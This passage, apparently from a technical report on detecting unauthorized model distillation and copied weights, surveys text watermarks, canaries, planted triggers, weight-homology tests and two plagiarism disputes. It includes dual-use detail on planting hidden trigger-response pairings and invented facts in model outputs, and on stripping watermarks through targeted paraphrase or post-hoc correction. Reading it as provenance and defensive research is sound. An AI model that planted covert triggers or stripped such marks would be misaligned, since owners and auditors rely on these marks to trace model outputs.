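Before the teacher generates each token, the software hashes the preceding few tokens (the window) together with the secret key to get a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. The software uses that number to split the whole vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then adds a fixed bonus δ to the logits of the green tokens. The lists change when the window changes.

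Setting δ = 3 multiplies the weight of every green token by about 20. If many words would fit and green tokens hold 25% of the probability, their share rises to 87%. But if the model gives a red token a 99% probability, it still writes that token 83% of the time. The watermark is therefore stronger where the wording can vary, and a passage of arithmetic or code carries less of it than one of ordinary prose.

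To look for the mark, the auditor recomputes the lists with the key and counts the green tokens. If G of T tokens are green and the lists contain a share γ of the vocabulary,

z = (G − γT) / √( γ(1 − γ)T )

Suppose that γ is 25% and that 27% of 10,000 independent tokens turn out green. The auditor expected 2,500 green tokens and found 2,700, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75 × 10,000), or about 43. That makes z about 4.6, which unmarked text would reach about twice in a million tries. A reader would not notice a surplus of two percentage points. With only 1,000 tokens, the same 27% would give a z of about 1.5, which is weak evidence of a watermark.

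Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, derive a more cautious p-value for testing a model in this way:

p = exp( −2n(g − γ)² )

where g is the green share over n contexts. In the example it comes to 0.0003 instead of two in a million. The formula assumes only that the contexts all end in different windows, so that each has its own independent green list. It is also valid when the auditor can see the suspect's token probabilities and averages the probability on green tokens instead of counting written words.

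### How a student inherits the mark

In watermarked answers, green tokens follow each window more often than they otherwise would, and a student trained on those answers learns some of that preference. The trace left in the student is called radioactivity. To measure it, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, had Llama-2-chat-7B write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens, and fine-tuned Llama-1-7B on them. They varied the share of the training text that was watermarked and filled the rest with unwatermarked text from the same teacher.

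The ordinary watermark detector works poorly on the student's writing, because most windows in new text never occurred in the training data, so the student has learned nothing about their green lists. The researchers improved the test in two ways. An auditor who can see token probabilities can feed the teacher's watermarked text through the suspect and score what the suspect would have written next at each point. This recreates the contexts in which it may have learned the pattern. An auditor who sees only text can prompt the suspect with the instructions given to the teacher and count a token only if its window also appears in the teacher's watermarked output.

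The results depend heavily on what the auditor can see and on whether the owner kept the answers that the developer collected.

| | Token probabilities available | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Owner has the collected answers | p below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% of the data marked | p below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked |
| Owner has only other marked text | p below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked | p below 10⁻⁵ with about 10% marked |

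The text-only test used about 1.5 million tokens generated from roughly 10,000 queries, and 600,000 of those tokens passed the filters. An ordinary customer could send that many queries, although the suspected model's developer might notice.

The owner's stored answers can still help when the developer trained on only some of them. In an experiment with 5% marked data and access to token probabilities, the p-value was below 10⁻³⁰ when one stored answer in ten had been part of the training data. When only one in 1,000 had, the p-value was about 10⁻⁶, much the same as with no records at all.

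The length of the window matters even more. When all the training text carried the mark, text-only detection gave a typical p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁴ with one preceding token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two, and about 0.04 with four. A short window recurs often, so the student has many chances to learn its green list, but it also makes the rule easier for an outsider to work out. Detecting the mark in the teacher's own text hardly depended on the window, so a watermark that works well for labelling AI text may be nearly useless against distillation.

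An auditor also has to test text similar to what the student was trained on. Sander and colleagues trained a student on English articles and then had it continue Wikipedia articles in several languages. The p-value was below 10⁻⁵⁰ in English but between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻² in the other languages. An auditor who doesn't know what the developer collected can legitimately test several languages or subjects and combine the p-values with a standard formula.

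In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), Chenchen Gu and colleagues deliberately trained student models to write with a teacher's watermark. The students learned three different watermarking schemes well enough for reliable detection, but they lost the watermark after further fine-tuning on normal text. Gu's team also points out that someone could use the technique to forge a victim's watermark on damaging text. If that happened, a watermark found in an audit of the suspect's training data might not have come from the teacher.

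### Repeated text and false alarms

The z-score assumes that each token's colour is independent of the others. But the same window followed by the same token always gets the same colour, so a token in a stock phrase that a model writes 100 times is counted as green either 100 times or never. In the example above, if every combination of window and token had occurred ten times, there would be only 1,000 independent observations, and the z-score should be 1.5 instead of 4.6. The auditor therefore counts each combination once.

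Removing repeated token combinations isn't enough when the prompts contain watermarked text. A suspect model that has never trained on the teacher's outputs may repeat phrases from the prompt and so produce more green tokens than expected by chance. When Sander and colleagues removed only the repeated combinations, such a model got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ in the text-only test, instead of the expected 0.5. When they also excluded every token whose window appeared in the prompt, the average was 0.42, close to the expected value.

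An owner can use the watermark key to calculate the test's false positive rate, but a mistake in the counting can still produce a tiny p-value against an innocent developer. The owner can check for such mistakes by running the whole test on models that predate the watermark, or with keys that nobody has used.

### Marks that leave the teacher's probabilities alone

A green-list bonus changes which words the teacher prefers, and a large enough bonus makes the writing worse. Other schemes change only where the randomness comes from. A language model normally picks its next token with random numbers. In the Gumbel-max scheme, the software uses the key and the window to give each candidate token v a number R between 0 and 1, then writes the token with the highest value of

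R^(1/p)

where p is the model's probability for that token. Suppose that "big" has a probability of 0.6 and happens to get R = 0.5, while "large" has 0.4 and gets R = 0.8. The values are 0.32 and 0.57, so the model writes "large". Averaged over all possible keys, each word still comes up exactly as often as the model intended. The detector checks whether the chosen tokens have suspiciously high values of R.

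*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, extends this scheme. The basic version always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so TextSeal chooses randomly between two keys to restore variety. In 6,000 paired comparisons across five languages, people saw no difference in quality between watermarked and unwatermarked text. Google uses a related design, SynthID-Text, in Gemini.

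A student can inherit a watermark that leaves the teacher's probabilities intact on average over keys, because the owner uses only one or two keys. After a given window, the same words get high numbers every time, and a student can learn this pattern. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) tested a mark with no repeating pattern on a robot's movements. After a student had learned to imitate the robot, detection was no better than chance (0.50 to 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A cruder mark that biased the movements in the same way whenever the robot was in the same state was detected with a score of 0.74 to 0.87 after imitation.

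Text watermarks face a similar trade-off, as Gu and colleagues found that students need many more examples to learn low-distortion marks. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared green-list watermarks with SynthID-Text on students trained on 200,000 answers. When the marks used a window of two preceding tokens, a test on a million tokens of the student's text gave a p-value of about 10⁻²³ for the green list and 0.58 for SynthID-Text. With one preceding token, both marks were easy to find.

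### How far marks survive

Pan's team also tried to remove the marks, using a teacher from the Chinese company Zhipu and two Llama students. The table shows the larger student's median p-values when the green list depends on one preceding token. It also shows the student's scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability scored out of 10. Before distillation, the student scored 2.64.

| Treatment | p-value with 30,000 tokens | MT-Bench |
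|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁷⁸ | 3.99 |
| Ordinary paraphrase of the training text | 10⁻⁷ | 3.40 |
| Paraphrase aimed at the watermark | 0.74 | 2.94 |
| Correction applied to the finished student | 0.01 | 4.02 |

Paraphrasing removed much of what the student had gained from the teacher, and an ordinary paraphrase still left a detectable mark. Correcting the finished student caused no measurable loss. Pan and colleagues count this as complete removal of the mark, which may be too strong. After the correction, the p-value was 0.10 with 10,000 tokens, 0.03 with 20,000 and 0.01 with 30,000, as one would expect if a faint mark remained. If the trend continued, z would reach about 4 at 100,000 tokens. The longer windows and SynthID-Text left a weaker mark to begin with.

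Marks can also weaken when nobody is trying to remove them. When Pan and colleagues trained a student on equal amounts of text from two teachers with exactly opposite green lists, the marks cancelled out. When one teacher used a green list and the other used SynthID-Text, both marks remained detectable but were much fainter. Adding more teachers, each with a random key, made detection steadily harder while the student's performance stayed the same. A developer who buys data from many suppliers may therefore end up with a model in which none of the teachers' owners can detect their mark.

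Two replies from 2026 try to make marks hold better. Xu and colleagues designed theirs around what a student is likely to learn. Their method consults a small proxy model, which stands in for the unknown student, and changes each token's logit in proportion to

q · (1 − L) for a green token, or −q · L for a red one

where q is the proxy's probability for the token and L is its total probability for the green list. If L is 0.5, a green token with q = 0.3 gets a score of 0.15, while one with q = 0.001 gets almost nothing. The plain green list gives both the same bonus, which wastes quality on words that the student would hardly ever write. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, the new method lowered the typical p-value from 0.09 to 0.01 at the same teacher accuracy.

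The mark still greatly reduces the teacher's accuracy. In the experiments that mixed marked and unmarked data, the marked teacher solved 52% of the problems, against 47% with a plain green list of comparable strength. The same model solved about 89% without a mark in another team's tests, though the set-ups differ. Xu and colleagues suggest marking only the answers sent to customers under suspicion, so that others receive unmarked answers. But a student trained on a mixture of marked and unmarked answers carries a weaker mark, and the advantage over the plain green list disappeared when the marked share was very small.

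Chang's team at Meta left the watermark as it was and improved the detector. They noticed that training on marked text moves a student's weights in a direction that depends on the key, besides the much larger movement that comes from learning the task. An outsider can't see the suspect's weights, so the test reconstructs the direction from text:

1. The auditor collects the suspect's answers to about 1,900 prompts.
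2. The teacher's owner has the teacher answer a separate set of prompts under the true key and under 999 decoy keys that it never used for customers.
3. For each collection of text, the auditor calculates how a small, clean probe model would have to change its weights to make that text more likely.
4. The auditor removes the directions of change that ordinary models have in common, which mostly reflect the task and the format.
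5. The auditor ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their remaining direction matches the suspect's.

If the true key ranks first, the p-value is 1/1,000. The test doesn't require a theory of how the watermark behaves in a student model, because the decoys go through the same procedure as the true key.

For each window length, Chang and colleagues tried the test on 1,200 students with 24 different architectures. All had learned mathematics from one teacher, and the threshold allowed one false alarm in 1,000. The test caught 79% of the students with the shortest window and 45% with the longest. Counting favoured tokens caught 29% and 1.3%, respectively. Llama students of a Qwen-based teacher were among the easiest to detect, so a keyed mark doesn't need the shared ancestry that some other inherited traits seem to require. Most of the students the test missed had failed to learn the task.

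However, the test did no better than chance when a tenth or less of the training text was marked. About three-quarters had to be marked for it to catch over 90% of the students at a false positive rate of 1%. Detection also depended on the subject tested. At the same false positive rate and with the longest window, the test caught 83% of the students on problems from the collection they had trained on, 38% on another set of competition problems, 10% on school mathematics and 1% in ordinary chat, equal to the false positive rate.

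Later training can make the mark harder to detect. Reinforcement learning left it in place, but further fine-tuning on clean reasoning text reduced the detection rate to 3% at a 5% false-alarm rate. A test with access to the students' token probabilities still detected 92% of them, but it relied on the text that the distiller had used. Detection may therefore fail when a developer keeps training after the distillation and releases only a commercial service.

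### Canaries and the rank test

A canary puts the random choice into one recognisable item, such as a catalogue number or an invented person's birthplace. Suppose an owner lists 1,000 possible birthplaces, draws one at random and has the teacher mention it whenever the invented person comes up. The auditor later asks the suspect to assign a probability to each of the 1,000 places. If the planted place ranks first, p = 1/1,000, and if it ranks fifth, p = 5/1,000. This is the same calculation as for the shadow models, with the 999 unplanted places used instead.

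Any model is more likely to name some places than others, because they are larger or more famous. This doesn't bias the test, since the owner was equally likely to draw a famous place or an obscure one. The test would be biased if the owner had picked a place to suit the story, because a model that wasn't distilled from the owner's might also be more likely to name that place.

The lowest p-value one canary can give is one divided by the length of the list it is ranked in. With lists of 1,000, two independent canaries that both rank first give a p-value of one in a million. But if an owner plants 20 canaries and reports only the best, there is about a 2% chance that at least one will rank first even for a model that wasn't trained on the owner's outputs, so the auditor must count all 20.

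Ordinary membership inference lacks this guarantee because, as Zhang and colleagues objected, an outsider can't retrain the suspect without the disputed text. Xu and colleagues also cite surveys in which most membership inference methods did little better than guessing on the data used to train large language models. Getting a model to recite the text isn't conclusive either, because models fail to reproduce much of what they trained on and sometimes complete passages they never saw.

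To use a canary, the model's owner draws one string at random from 1,000 candidates and plants it in the model's outputs. A suspect model that never trained on those outputs is no more likely to favor the planted string than any of the 999 unused ones. The unused strings therefore serve as a baseline, which is needed because the owner can't compare the suspect with a version of itself that differs only in whether it trained on the outputs.

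In Sander and colleagues' 2024 experiments, ordinary membership inference gave p-values as low as 10⁻³⁰ when the owner knew exactly which answers the developer had used and could see the student's token probabilities. Such a p-value answers Zhang's objection only if the collected answers differ from the comparison answers by chance alone. An owner can ensure this by having the teacher write two answers to each prompt, then randomly choosing which one to send to the customer and which to withhold. A model that wasn't trained on the delivered answers should assign them a higher probability than the withheld ones for about half the prompts. If a suspect model does so for 550 of 1,000 prompts, the p-value is below 0.001. This test doesn't require the owner to plant false information, but it may miss a student that learned the teacher's general style without memorizing which of two similar answers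 it was trained on.

Canaries must also survive data cleaning. A random string is easy to spot, and developers routinely delete odd or repeated text. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, instead wrote plausible passages about things that don't exist, each with several invented attributes. Models remembered these better when the passages were longer, more frequent and more varied in the attributes they covered. The method suits publishers who want to know whether anyone trained on their documents, but a chatbot's owner who used it would be giving customers false information that they might believe. The falsehoods of Claude 3 that turned up in Claude 4 worked in much the same way by accident, but nobody had drawn them at random, so they had no exact error rate.

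### Triggers and other planted behaviour

A trigger is a phrase that the owner secretly pairs with a particular response in some of the teacher's answers, so that a student trained on them will give that response when given the phrase and otherwise behave normally.

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a pairing passes from teacher to student during distillation. They had a second model work it into 10% of a teacher's reasoning traces and fine-tuned three students on the result. With 20 test queries, they found the planted response in 99% to 100% of trials. With five queries, the rate was 98% or more for two students but only 55% for Llama-3.2-3B. False alarms on models without the mark ranged from 0 to 2%. The pairing remained after three attempts to remove it, all of which made the student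 worse at mathematics. Paraphrasing strengthened the pairing, probably because a paraphrase keeps the association while changing the words around it.

Those false alarm rates come from 100 trials with different prompts on the same few innocent models, so they don't show how often some other innocent model would give the planted response. It would probably almost never give an unusual phrase, but that is a judgement. An owner can replace that judgement with a calculated probability by drawing the response at random from a long list, which makes the trigger a kind of canary and allows the rank test.

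In the same experiments, one comparison method, an older scheme that marks text by swapping synonyms, raised a false alarm in at least 76% of trials on unmarked models. This happened because those models also use the synonyms the scheme favours.

Watermarks made of ordinary behaviour have the same weakness. *Asking Back* (2026) defines a behavioural watermark as any yes-or-no feature of a reply that a hidden instruction makes the teacher show at a known rate. Many assistants already end their replies with a question or use a certain layout, and separate training could easily produce such habits. Convergent learning could therefore fully explain a match, unless the owner randomly selects the prompts on which the teacher shows the behaviour and tests whether the suspect follows that selection.

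Owners can also train a mark into the teacher's weights, so that the mark appears in its outputs without special software. *MarkTune* (2025) distilled a marked Llama2-7B model into another Llama2-7B using the teacher's full token probabilities, and the detection rate fell only from 98% to 92%. The experiment did not include smaller students.

An experimental design published in 2026 ties the mark to the teacher's internal activity. When one of a chosen set of neurons is active, the teacher slightly raises or lowers the probabilities of 256 randomly chosen tokens in a secret pattern. The auditor checks whether the suspect shows the same probability shifts in the same contexts, and compares the match with 1,000 random patterns. A Qwen2.5-1.5B student trained on the token probabilities of a marked Qwen2.5-7B clearly passed the detection threshold. A student trained on the teacher's text did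 not pass it, with p-values of 0.012 and 0.035 for two versions of the match score.

This result is encouraging for owners who share token probabilities, but it is weak evidence for other owners. With text alone, the experiment did not meet its own standard, and it tested only one teacher and one student from the same family. The p-values also rely on the assumption that the scores of random patterns follow a normal distribution. Counting how many of the 1,000 patterns scored better than the true one would have been safer.

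### Rewriting answers to deter distillation

Ma's team instead used the same rewriting technique to make the teacher's traces bad training material. A second model rewrites each trace so that the final answer stays correct and the text still reads sensibly, but a student learns little from it. The researchers refined the rewriting instructions by training trial students and keeping the instructions that hurt the students' performance most. With the best instructions, students solved fewer than 20% of the problems in two mathematics collections, up to 61 percentage points less than students trained on the original traces.

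The teacher's own accuracy rose by about 3 points on one collection and 22 on the other, but the teacher had only 7 billion parameters and the rewriter, GPT-OSS-120B, corrected its mistakes. The owner of a leading model has no better model to do the rewriting, and running a second model on every answer costs money. Accuracy also measures only the final answer. A customer who reads the reasoning to check it or learn from it gets text that was rewritten to be hard to learn from.

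Simpler alterations do little good. Jiang found that paraphrasing left the student's mathematical ability intact, and also tried replacing some of the teacher's answers with plausible wrong ones. Even when 30% were wrong, the student's results in mathematics and programming barely changed, while its MT-Bench score fell from 8.20 to 7.63. At that rate, an honest customer would have received wrong answers to nearly a third of their questions. Jiang's results may differ from Ma's partly because Jiang's student was already a capable model before distillation, so the bad examples did less damage.

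Deterrence and marking can also work against each other. Ma and colleagues tested them separately, using one set of instructions to impair the student model and another to mark it without impairing it. Chang's detector mostly missed students that had learned little, so an owner who makes outputs less useful for training may also lose the evidence of distillation.

The September advisory from the American security agencies also recommends altering responses to suspected distillers. If the suspicion is wrong, an ordinary customer gets worse answers and can't tell why. The firm whose software tests reportedly drew Anthropic's attention would have been such a customer. A watermark that people can't perceive does much less harm to a wrongly suspected customer.

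### Marked text in circulation

Ordinary users already receive watermarked text, for reasons that have little to do with distillation. According to Anthropic's help page on marking, Claude models launched in the EU since 2 August 2026 embed watermarks in their text, in line with a European code of practice on AI-generated content. They do so wherever people use those models. Android Authority's *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (2026) adds that the watermarks remain when text is copied and can survive some editing.

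Watermarking can harm people who wrote the text themselves. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press office that uses Claude only to tidy or translate a human draft could end up with a document marked as AI-generated. If such documents later enter a training set, they also carry Claude's mark into models whose developers thought they were collecting human writing.

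The main limit of any mark is that it can't prove how the developer got the marked text. A developer who trains on reposted answers, or on a public dataset of them, will have a model with a genuine mark. A very small p-value doesn't rule this out, because it only shows how confident the auditor can be that the mark is there. With enough tokens, even a faint mark gives a tiny p-value.

The strength of the mark is a better guide to how much of the teacher's text the student was trained on. Text-only tests detected the mark only when about a tenth or more of the fine-tuning data carried it, unless the teacher's owner had kept its answers. Scattered web pages are unlikely to supply that much of one teacher's writing, but a single downloaded dataset could, and the developer might not know which model wrote it.

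An owner who gives each customer a different key could trace a mark in the suspect model to the account that received the text, though not necessarily to whoever trained on it. The owner would have to correct for the number of keys tested. With 10,000 customers, a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰ becomes 10⁻⁶, which is still convincing. A distiller could defeat the scheme by spreading the work over hundreds of accounts, because each key would then mark only a small part of the training data. A customer who posts answers publicly could also be wrongly blamed if someone else trains on them.

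Watermarks and canaries can't help identify a model that was distilled before the marking began. As Rawat and colleagues note, watermark tests require control of the teacher, and an owner can't add a key to answers that customers have already collected. In these cases, the auditor has only comparison-based tests and whatever records exist.

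## Telling copied weights from copied outputs

Most of the tests so far look for a teacher's influence on what the suspect model writes or predicts. When the suspect's weights are public, an auditor can also test whether they were derived from another model's weights. That test can be far more conclusive, but it detects copied weights rather than distillation. To copy weights, a developer must have the file, through a licence, a leak or a theft, whereas distillation requires only the model's outputs.

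### Why weights show where training began

A new model's weights start as random numbers. Many different settings of the weights produce exactly the same behaviour, such as those that differ only in the order of the model's internal units. Training only pushes the weights in directions that change the output, so it doesn't tend to move a model from one of these equivalent settings to another. Two models that start from different random numbers therefore end up with unrelated weights, even if they learn to do the same things, while a fine-tuned copy's weights stay close to the original's.

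Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, sampled the weights of a heavily compressed copy of Mistral-7B and found a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original model and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

A student trained on a teacher's text builds on its own initial weights, not the teacher's, so Bin Adil and Aamir say that no method that compares weights can detect distillation. For the same reason, *AttnDiff* (2026), a study of model fingerprints, lists one of R1's students as a descendant of the Qwen model it was trained from, not of R1.

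Shared training data has little effect on comparisons of weights, though it confounds many tests of behaviour. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, trained four small models using two random seeds and two datasets. Models with the same seed had clearly related weights even when their data differed, while models with different seeds had no significant match even when trained on the same data. The experiment also suggests that two developers who happened to use the same design, software and seed would get related weights without copying anything, though such a coincidence would be rare.

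### A test based on the order of neurons

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this difference into a test with an exact p-value. The null hypothesis is that the two models started from independently drawn random weights. The paper explicitly counts a student distilled from another model's outputs as independent of that model.

The test relies on the order of the neurons in each layer of a language model. A layer contains thousands of neurons, units that each compute a number from the layer's input. If someone swaps two neurons in a layer along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the model behaves exactly as before. The random starting weights favour no particular order and ordinary training treats all neurons alike, so their order in the finished file is arbitrary. A fine-tuned copy inherits that order, which an independently trained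 model would match only by chance.

For models A and B with the same architecture, the auditor proceeds as follows:

1. Take each neuron's incoming weights in one layer of A and compute their cosine similarity with those of every neuron in the same layer of B.
2. Pair the neurons of A and B one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Check whether the pairing follows the order in the files (neuron 5 with neuron 5, neuron 900 with neuron 900) by computing the rank correlation r between the two positions.
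4. Convert r into a p-value and combine the p-values of all the layers.

If the models are independent, every pairing is equally likely. With four neurons there are 24 possible pairings, so a perfect match in order has a 1 in 24 chance. With ten neurons, the chance is 1 in 3.6 million. For a layer of h neurons, the auditor computes

t = r · √( (h − 2) / (1 − r²) )

and looks up how often a t-distribution with h − 2 degrees of freedom exceeds that value. A layer of Llama 2 7B has 11,008 neurons, so a correlation of only 0.05 gives a t of about 5.3 and a p-value below one in ten million.

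The random starting weights fix the test's false positive rate, as randomness does for a canary, whatever the training data. The proof needs only one of the two models to have been trained in the ordinary way, so an owner can rely on the result without trusting the suspect's developer.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture. Of the 210 pairs, all 69 related ones had extremely small p-values, including those with Llemma, which had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of Llama 2's original amount. Comparing outputs would have been misleading, because Llama 2's token probabilities were closer to those of the first Llama, which Meta had trained separately, than to those of its own descendant CodeLlama. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2 70B.

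To look for false alarms, the researchers trained two models with the same design on the same data, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. The 16 p-values they computed during training ranged from 0.03 to 0.93, about the range expected by chance.

The exact test is easy to evade because a developer can shuffle the neurons before releasing the model, so Zhu's team designed a second test for disguised copies. In Llama-type models, each neuron computes two numbers and multiplies them, so anyone who moves a neuron has to move both parts. The auditor pairs the neurons of the two models once by the first number and once by the second, then checks whether the two pairings agree. The test still detected a copy when the researchers replaced any one of its 32 blocks of neurons with a newly trained one. It also works across different architectures. It has no proven error rate,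 but its values for 141 unrelated pairs of models were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be.

Neither test shows which model came first, or whether one descends from the other or both descend from a common ancestor. A negative result also does not rule out distillation. For example, Zhang and Goldstein found no significant relationship between the weights of DeepSeek-V3 and those of Kimi K2, an earlier model from Moonshot AI. This is good evidence that Moonshot did not build K2 from DeepSeek's weights, but it does not show whose text Moonshot trained K2 on.

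### A fingerprint from internal activity

Another approach compares what the models compute. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives two models the same 200 or so test sentences and compares their internal vectors with CKA, the similarity score explained earlier. At layer 18, Llama 2 7B scored 0.997 with a model derived from it and 0.22 with an unrelated one. Llemma still scored 0.996, and shuffling the neurons did not change the score.

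REEF gives a similarity score without a p-value, so the auditor has to choose a threshold by looking at unrelated models. Some of those score very high, and Zhang and Goldstein found values above 0.9 between certain layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which have no known common ancestor. On a public benchmark, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, REEF detected 63% of related pairs, while Zhang and Goldstein's own comparison of weights detected all of them. Convergence between independent models causes errors in REEF but not in a test based on neuron order.

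One of the models in REEF's experiments had in effect been distilled, which might still make REEF seem useful for detecting distillation. FuseLLM-7B started from the weights of Llama 2 and learned from the token probabilities of two other models, OpenLLaMA and MPT. It scored 0.9996 with Llama 2, 0.67 with OpenLLaMA and 0.62 with MPT. The researchers count all three as correct identifications, since unrelated models averaged 0.24 in their main comparison.

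Geometry casts doubt on the last two. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two tables of numbers, so a score of 0.9996 puts FuseLLM 1.6 degrees from Llama 2, and 0.67 puts it about 48 degrees from OpenLLaMA. If the researchers used the same sentences and layers throughout, Llama 2 itself must be between 46 and 50 degrees from OpenLLaMA, which means a score of 0.65 to 0.69. In that case, FuseLLM would have scored about the same without learning anything from OpenLLaMA.

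### Testing for the order of the training data

If the suspect model is available only as a commercial service, the auditor can't compare weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this situation. A palimpsest is a parchment on which older writing remains faintly visible under newer writing. Similarly, language models remember examples from late in their training slightly better than earlier ones, and traces of the order persist after fine-tuning.

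Developers normally shuffle their training data, so a model with no connection to a training run can't systematically assign higher probability to the examples that came late in it. The order doesn't have to be secret, but whoever runs the test must know it, and usually only the original model's developer does.

The first version of the test assumes that the owner can query the suspect. The owner measures the probability the suspect assigns to each of many training examples, subtracts the corresponding figure for an unrelated reference model, and correlates the differences with the examples' positions in the training order. The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but the number of examples can be very large. By the same formula as for neurons, a correlation of 0.01 gives a t of 1 with 10,000 examples, which is not statistically significant. With a million examples, t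 is 10 and the p-value is about 10⁻²³.

The researchers tested more than 40 public models that others had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, two families with published training data. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. The test used about 100,000 tokens of queries per Pythia model and 5 million per OLMo model. The three Pythia models with the highest p-values had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also works, less precisely, when the service returns only text. It also showed that a popular research model's documentation names the wrong version of its training data (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

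In the second version, the owner has only some text and suspects that a copy of the model wrote it. One method counts how often eight-token sequences from the text occur in each batch of training data, and checks whether they occur more often in later batches. The index for this took up 1.4 terabytes. Even when the text came directly from the original model, the typical p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens and 0.002 with 6.4 million.

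The other method needs far less text but much more computing. The owner repeats the last part of the training run several times with the data in a new order, then checks whether the text is more probable under the real model than under these alternatives. With very small models, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. With a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and 640 tokens, the typical p-value was 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or more. If a training run costs $100 million, each repetition of its last 1% would cost about $1 million. The method also failed to detect the small models after they were fine-tuned on as little as 1% of the original amount of data.

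A positive result doesn't by itself distinguish copied weights from copied outputs. The null hypothesis is that the suspect is independent of the owner's training run, and a distilled student also violates it, because it learned from text that the run's model generated. The second version of the test works only because such text carries traces of the training order. The query experiments tested only fine-tuned or averaged copies, so it isn't known how much of the trace a distilled student would inherit. It is probably very little, since finding the trace in text takes so many tokens. A strong correlation would therefore suggest copied weights, but the p-value doesn't measure how strongly it favors them over copied outputs.

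### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

Two public disputes show what can go wrong when an accuser uses a similarity score without a known error rate. The first began in July 2025, when Yoon, Chun and colleagues published *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* under the name HonestAGI. They accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. They suspected "upcycling", in which a developer copies parts of a smaller model several times to make a larger one and then continues training.

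As evidence, they calculated how widely the numbers varied in each of the four weight matrices of every layer's attention mechanism, which lets a model draw on earlier tokens. This produced four curves per model, with one point for each layer. The curves for Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs among the twelve models they compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7.

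Those other pairs show that models share part of this feature anyway, since their weights tend to vary with depth in similar ways. Twelve models form only 66 pairs, and many of the twelve belong to the same family, so the auditor can't tell from them how often an unrelated pair would reach 0.93 by chance. Nor can the auditor find out by shuffling layers, as they could with neurons. Early and late layers do different work, so a shuffled curve doesn't represent what an innocent developer might have produced.

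The method still performed well in Zhang and Goldstein's benchmark, where it caught 99% of related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones. If a correlation of 0.927 is above the benchmark's threshold, it multiplies the odds of descent by almost 100. Someone who had put the chance at one in a hundred would then put it at about one in two, which is enough to justify an investigation but not to announce plagiarism.

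The accusers also pointed to a copyright notice. According to zhangxinyue (2025) on the news site TMTPost, Huawei's published code contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". This suggests Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, which developers often do under open licences. Code that runs a model is separate from the model's weights, so the notice is weak evidence that Huawei copied the weights.

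Huawei's laboratory denied the accusation the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). Bin Adil and Aamir report that the accusers' repository then disappeared and that no neutral party reran the analysis. Zhang and Goldstein still list Pangu among models of unclear origin. The dispute is unresolved, so it would be wrong to cite it as a proven copy or a proven false alarm. Huawei published the weights, so an outside auditor could apply the neuron test for models with different architectures.

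### Upstage's Solar Open and GLM

The second dispute has a clearer outcome. On 1 January 2026, Ko Seok-hyun, head of the Korean start-up Sionic AI, claimed that its rival Upstage had derived Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage was competing in a government programme that required models trained from scratch. Ko's evidence was a 96.8% similarity between parts of the two models' LayerNorm parameters, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

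LayerNorm parameters are the numbers by which a model rescales its internal vectors between computations. They usually start at 1 and stay positive, and many remain fairly close to one another. This makes cosine similarity a very poor measure for them, because any two lists of similar positive numbers point in nearly the same direction. If two unrelated lists both have mean m and standard deviation s, their expected cosine similarity is about

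m² / (m² + s²)

With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.18, it comes to 0.968. Two unrelated models could therefore produce the figure that Ko cited.

The remedy is to subtract each list's mean before comparing them, which turns cosine similarity into an ordinary correlation. *solar vs glm*, an analysis from Sionic AI's own code repository, did this and found a correlation of about 0.01 between Solar and GLM. The correlation was 0.02 for Microsoft's Phi, an unrelated model, and about 1.0 for INTELLECT, a true descendant of GLM. The similarity therefore came from a feature that unrelated models share. Shuffling one list would also have exposed the problem, because the cosine similarity would have barely changed.

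Upstage disclosed its training records at a public session on 2 January. It also had to explain its published code. According to Digital Today, the company had reused parts of Hugging Face's open-source code to make the model easy for others to run, and it corrected the licence notice. *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* (Yoo, 2026) reported that the dispute ended within days with a public apology and technical verification.

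Upstage was accused of copying weights, and the verification cleared it of that. A developer can train a model from scratch on data that includes another model's answers, so neither the correlation of 0.01 nor a random starting point would rule out distillation.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

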